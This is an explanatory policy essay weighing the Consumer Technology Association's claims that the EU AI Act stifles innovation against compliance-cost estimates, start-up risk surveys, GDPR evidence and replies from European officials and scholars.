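In April 2024, when state legislatures were considering hundreds of AI bills, Shapiro asked for "preemptive national rules for AI" in the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Statement on the Need for National Artificial Intelligence Rules* (2024). He did not mention Europe in the statement, although he attacked European regulation in an op-ed that month. His complaint was about fragmentation, and the EU would have been a poor example of that because it has one AI law for 27 countries.

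In September 2025, Kinsey Fabrizio of the CTA told a House subcommittee that the AI Act was "A Cautionary Tale" about acting hastily with rigid rules, and that companies were already holding back features in Europe (Fabrizio, 2025, *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*). She warned that America could lose engineering and manufacturing jobs if it adopted that model. Citing more than 1,000 AI bills in American states, she also asked Congress to stop states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar moratorium in July.

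Fabrizio presented the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write a national framework. But if Congress did nothing, companies would have neither state AI laws nor a federal one for ten years, so the moratorium went well beyond asking for one set of rules instead of fifty. She said the federal framework should include "baseline expectations around explainability, documentation and testing", and the AI Act has duties on all three. She objected to detailed requirements that apply to every company in the same way.

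A month later, in the Washington Examiner's *Trump gets it right on AI* (2025), Shapiro warned about Colorado instead of Europe. He wrote that the state would soon require large AI platforms "to test for every possible harmful use". This considerably exaggerates the Colorado law, which at the time covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The CTA itself had cited part of the law that March, using its protection for companies that follow a recognized risk management framework as a precedent for the CTA's own safe harbor.

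In comments to the White House science office in October 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked the administration to urgently revise the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, because states increasingly used it as a baseline for their own bills. The CTA also proposed that companies that follow the framework should count as compliant. Its position is a little awkward, because it wants the framework to protect companies but not to serve as the basis for state mandates. It also asked the office to call formally for a moratorium on state AI laws.

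On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Shapiro welcomed it in a CTA statement, saying that states had passed over 100 AI bills that year and that only a single national standard would keep the United States competitive with China. He did not mention Europe. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. Trump's order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and called for a legislative proposal, so the CTA still needed Congress to pass a national standard.

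## Does the Act stifle European innovation, and what do its defenders reply?

No European official or scholar seems to have answered Shapiro or the CTA by name. The Act's defenders usually reply to the general claim, popular with American companies and politicians, that European rules stifle innovation. Some Europeans share that view. Vittorio Colao, a former Italian innovation minister, said in October 2026 that the Act was too complex, according to *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright* (Constantin, 2026).

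### What a small company would pay

The best-known estimate of the cost to a small company comes from DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels industry association. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), estimated in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that a company with 50 workers would pay €320,000 to €600,000 initially, and then up to €150,000 a year, if its AI product were high-risk under Annex I, the list of product safety laws. She was writing in March 2026, during the negotiations on the digital omnibus, and wanted lawmakers to postpone the Act's duties and to regulate AI in machines, medical devices and radio equipment through those sectors' own laws.

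Her two initial figures come from different studies. The lower one is the top of a range in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out before the Commission proposed the Act. They relied on one expert, Koen Cobbaert, who worked on health software at Philips. He estimated what a company with 100 employees would pay to bring one medical device to market. The researchers then assumed that about half of most cost items was fixed and the other half grew with the number of staff.

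For a company of 50 with no quality management system, this gave €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. A company that already had such a system would pay €159,000 to €202,000. DIGITALEUROPE's €320,000 is therefore the upper estimate for a company without one. That is a strange choice for medical device makers, because most established ones already have a quality system. About €71,000 of the €319,000 is also a yearly running cost rather than an initial one.

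Even the range for companies with a quality system may be too high. It includes €62,400 for an employee to maintain the system, although the researchers say elsewhere that such a company would have this expense anyway. Without that item, the range falls to about €97,000 to €140,000. On the other hand, the researchers priced staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists. They also left out legal advice and the sales a company loses while it waits for certification.

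The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote lists €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel, so at least half of this "initial" cost recurs every year. The association and its partner interviewed 23 AI providers, including the French model developer Mistral, about technical standards that were still unfinished. The summary in *Making digital regulation work* gives a starting figure of about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies.

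The title of Bonefeld-Dahl's article includes a figure of €31 billion, but her text omits it and puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. The €31 billion matches a 2021 estimate by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, for the cost to the EU economy over five years. CEPS called his estimate grossly exaggerated in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Mueller had apparently added 17 percent to all spending on AI, but CEPS expected the main duties to cover only about a tenth of AI systems. Many companies would also be doing some of the required work already.

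### How many companies would pay it

The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, an appliedAI Institute for Europe study funded by the Bavarian government, found a higher share among German start-ups. The researchers used language models to collect 2,451 AI uses from public descriptions of 628 start-ups and classify them under the Act. Human experts then reviewed the results. Of the 559 companies they could classify, 25 percent had at least one high-risk use, 26 percent had transparency duties but no high-risk use, and 48 percent had neither.

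The two estimates measure slightly different things. The institute classified each company by its riskiest use, so a start-up with one high-risk product and five harmless ones counts as high-risk. The share of high-risk products is probably lower. But counting companies makes more sense for assessing Shapiro's argument, because even one high-risk product obliges a start-up to have a quality management system. Some companies may no longer count as high-risk, because the omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" after the institute finished its work.

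The cost is serious for the companies that remain. The median start-up had raised €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk group. Even the Commission study's figure of €216,000 to €319,000 would use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of that.

The Commission nevertheless left quality management systems out of its official cost estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had them. That may be a fair assumption for a large medical device maker, but the Commission's supporting study says small companies are less likely to have them.

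So Shapiro is right to worry about perhaps a quarter of German AI start-ups, but about half have almost no duties under the Act. The share of affected companies is even smaller among all small businesses, most of which don't develop AI. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, cites the Commission's conclusion that the Act would not affect most small businesses.

Another argument is that the Act mainly burdens Americans. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) of the Washington think tank ITIF points out that American companies supply most of the general-purpose models used in Europe. Of the 12 developers likely to have models above the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", seven are American and one is European. If she is right, the rules for the most capable models cost European start-ups very little directly, which weakens Shapiro's case. Start-ups could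 still suffer if an American developer withheld a model they needed.

### The GDPR as a precedent

The GDPR is the closest precedent whose effects have been measured. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect in May 2018, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 percent.

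The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would fail, and that users lost good apps as well as bad ones. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by 32 percent. They did not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained.

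The study's weakness is that it had few unaffected apps to use as a control group, because the GDPR applies to any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is based. The researchers therefore had to compare the market before and after the law. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the missing apps: Google was clearing outdated and low-quality ones out of its store at the time. More than a month before the GDPR applied, nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day, which looks more like a decision by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not drop in the same way.

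That is a good objection to the finding about departures, but a weaker one to the finding about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been the cause. The decline started before the GDPR applied, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or perhaps because something else put them off. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. So the GDPR probably left Europe with fewer apps, though the reduction may be far smaller than a third.

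It is hard to say how much of this would apply to the AI Act. The GDPR affected almost every app that collects personal data. It also made advertising less profitable, and 38 percent of the ad-funded developers in the survey reported lower revenue. The AI Act's heavy duties cover far fewer products, and most of these duties don't directly affect how a company earns money. But complying with the high-risk rules probably costs much more per product than making a simple app comply with the GDPR. Most likely, fewer new products would appear in a few fields, such as health and recruitment, and little would change elsewhere.

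### Other reasons for Europe's lag

Europe had few very large technology companies before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused the shortage, though it could make it worse.

Critics of regulation often cite the September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) cites it for the view that the costs of regulation, especially for smaller companies, exceed its benefits. But Draghi also called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment each year, as Davies reports, and changing the AI Act would directly supply very little of that. His report came out a month after the Act entered into force, which was too early to measure the Act's effects.

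Bonefeld-Dahl combines Draghi's investment figure with an estimate that overcomplicated rules could cost the EU around €500 billion a year. DIGITALEUROPE scaled up a 2014 estimate to reach that total, which covers far more than technology law. The association calculates that the AI Act accounts for less than 1 percent of the total and that cybersecurity rules cost 18 times as much as the Act. In October 2026 she said that Europe's technology ambitions would depend on investment, public purchasing, adoption and scale, according to Tech.eu's *DIGITALEUROPE* (2026).

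The fullest reply to the general claim comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that more basic differences explain the American lead:

- Europe's market is still divided, so a start-up that expands from Portugal to Poland has to deal with another language and another set of national laws.
- European capital markets give growing companies less money.
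- Bankruptcy law in much of Europe is harder on founders who fail, which discourages people from taking the risk.
- The United States has been better at attracting talented people from abroad.

Shapiro accepts some of this, and the pension investment he hopes for has begun. In September 2026 the Dutch pension fund ABP put €250 million into a fund for growing European technology companies, according to Vels.

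Bradford makes a good case that regulation did not create the gap. The AI Act may still do harm, because a company can have trouble both raising money and paying for compliance. Her point about capital makes Shapiro's worry about small companies more plausible, since a €250,000 bill is harder to pay where investors are less generous.

Meyers and de Streel think that the effect of regulation depends on how lawmakers design it. They wrote their paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a project supported by regulators and companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. They give the example of GSM, the mobile phone standard that the EU made compulsory, which helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. The GDPR, by contrast, did not produce the strong European privacy technology industry that lawmakers had hoped for. They favour rules that set ambitious goals and let companies choose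 how to meet them, with guidance that companies can rely on.

The AI Act does reasonably well on the first point, since it sets broad requirements such as "adequate accuracy". It has done badly on guidance, because the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines were late. *Making digital regulation work* says that large companies, many from outside Europe, also dominate the committees that write the standards. If these companies write standards that only big compliance departments can follow, the Act could protect them from smaller European rivals.

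### Replies from officials and founders

Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, defended the Act at a San Francisco conference in April 2026. "I wouldn't say that regulation is the enemy of innovation," he said in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*. He argued that companies want security and that Europe gives them one AI law for 450 million people, while American states each write their own. But he also said Europe had to learn from the United States about flexibility and innovation.

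Shapiro could agree with nearly all of that, since he has praised Europe's single set of rules and wants the same in the United States. One law saves a company from complying with 27 different ones, but that law could still be too demanding.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave a different reply in September 2026, telling Axios (2026) that the United States often ends up addressing the same safety concerns through state laws and court cases. If she is right, a European start-up would escape less regulation by moving to America than Shapiro's comparison suggests.

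The CTA has also given the Act's supporters a platform. Caitlín Higgins Ní Chinnéide, Ireland's consul general for the southwestern United States, appeared on a panel with the CTA executive Tiffany Moore at CES in January 2026. Higgins Ní Chinnéide said that Ireland supports the risk-based approach because AI technologies "require shared rules to scale", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES26* (2026). The article mentions no disagreement between her and Moore.

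Alexandra Pinto Castellanos, the Hoursec founder who welcomed Europe's rules, is a small counterexample to Shapiro's argument. She grew up in Colombia and studied at Stanford, but disliked parts of American business life and moved to Switzerland, then the Netherlands. She told Davies that she appreciated European values. However, Hoursec makes AI chips, and the Act regulates AI systems and models, so the company may have little to comply with. At the same event, the chief of staff of the French quantum computing company Quandela complained that it was much easier for start-ups to raise money in the United States.

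### Measuring the Act's own effect

The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on the companies that must meet them. Researchers can only look for companies and investors that have changed their plans in anticipation.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe found no sign that investors were avoiding high-risk start-ups, which had raised €7.2 million on average, against €5.7 million for low-risk ones. This is weak evidence in the Act's favour, because the funding data date from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, and a few very well-funded companies pull up the averages. Health start-ups may also need more money than others regardless of the law.

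Bonefeld-Dahl offers the kind of example that Shapiro never gives. Animals kept setting off the safety barriers at a factory and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It abandoned the project after looking at the requirements, which included evidence about bias and monitoring after launch. She does not name the company, but the story is believable, and the camera would have been a real improvement. The omnibus addresses this case, since AI requirements for machinery will now come through machinery law.

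Her other example is less convincing. She says the Act could treat each of the 300 apps a carmaker's employees build every week as a new generative AI model. But an app built on an existing model is not normally a new model, so most of these apps should not trigger a model developer's duties.

Product delays are just as hard to attribute to the Act. In early 2025, GZERO Media blamed strict European regulation for the slow arrival of Meta's AI glasses, but only the Act's bans and AI literacy duty applied at the time. Privacy law is at least as likely a cause.

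The omnibus may make a better test possible, because it moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope but left medical devices in. Economists could compare AI investment in the two industries over the next few years, though they would have to allow for many other differences between them.

### The CTA's own scorecard

The CTA's Global Innovation Scorecard grades governments on conditions for innovation, such as taxes, broadband and research spending. As Shapiro acknowledged in RealClearWorld, the 2023 edition placed the EU in its top category, "Innovation Champion".

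Shapiro blames European policy for the lack of giant companies, but his own association had just given the EU its highest grade in a ranking based largely on policy. The grade does not strictly contradict him, because a place can have good universities and fast broadband and still produce few giant companies, and a 2023 grade cannot measure the effects of a law passed in 2024. Still, it shows that the CTA did not think the GDPR and Europe's other rules outweighed its strengths. The awards that the CTA gave five EU countries in January 2025 suggest the same, although most of the AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect.

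### What the EU has conceded

The EU accepted part of Shapiro's argument when it simplified the Act. Lawmakers acknowledged the compliance burden and widened relief for smaller companies, both of which fit his point about costs that only large companies can absorb. But they did not accept that Europe would be more innovative without the Act.

Much of the European criticism also concerned timing and practical details. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* that only eight member states had clearly named the authorities that small companies were supposed to consult. For *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people from companies and civil society groups and found broad support for the Act's aims, along with concerns about putting it into practice.

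A delay allows time to finish the late standards and set up the missing authorities, but it does not make compliance much cheaper. As the law stands, a small company developing a new heart monitor will still pay about the same amount to comply, but a year later.
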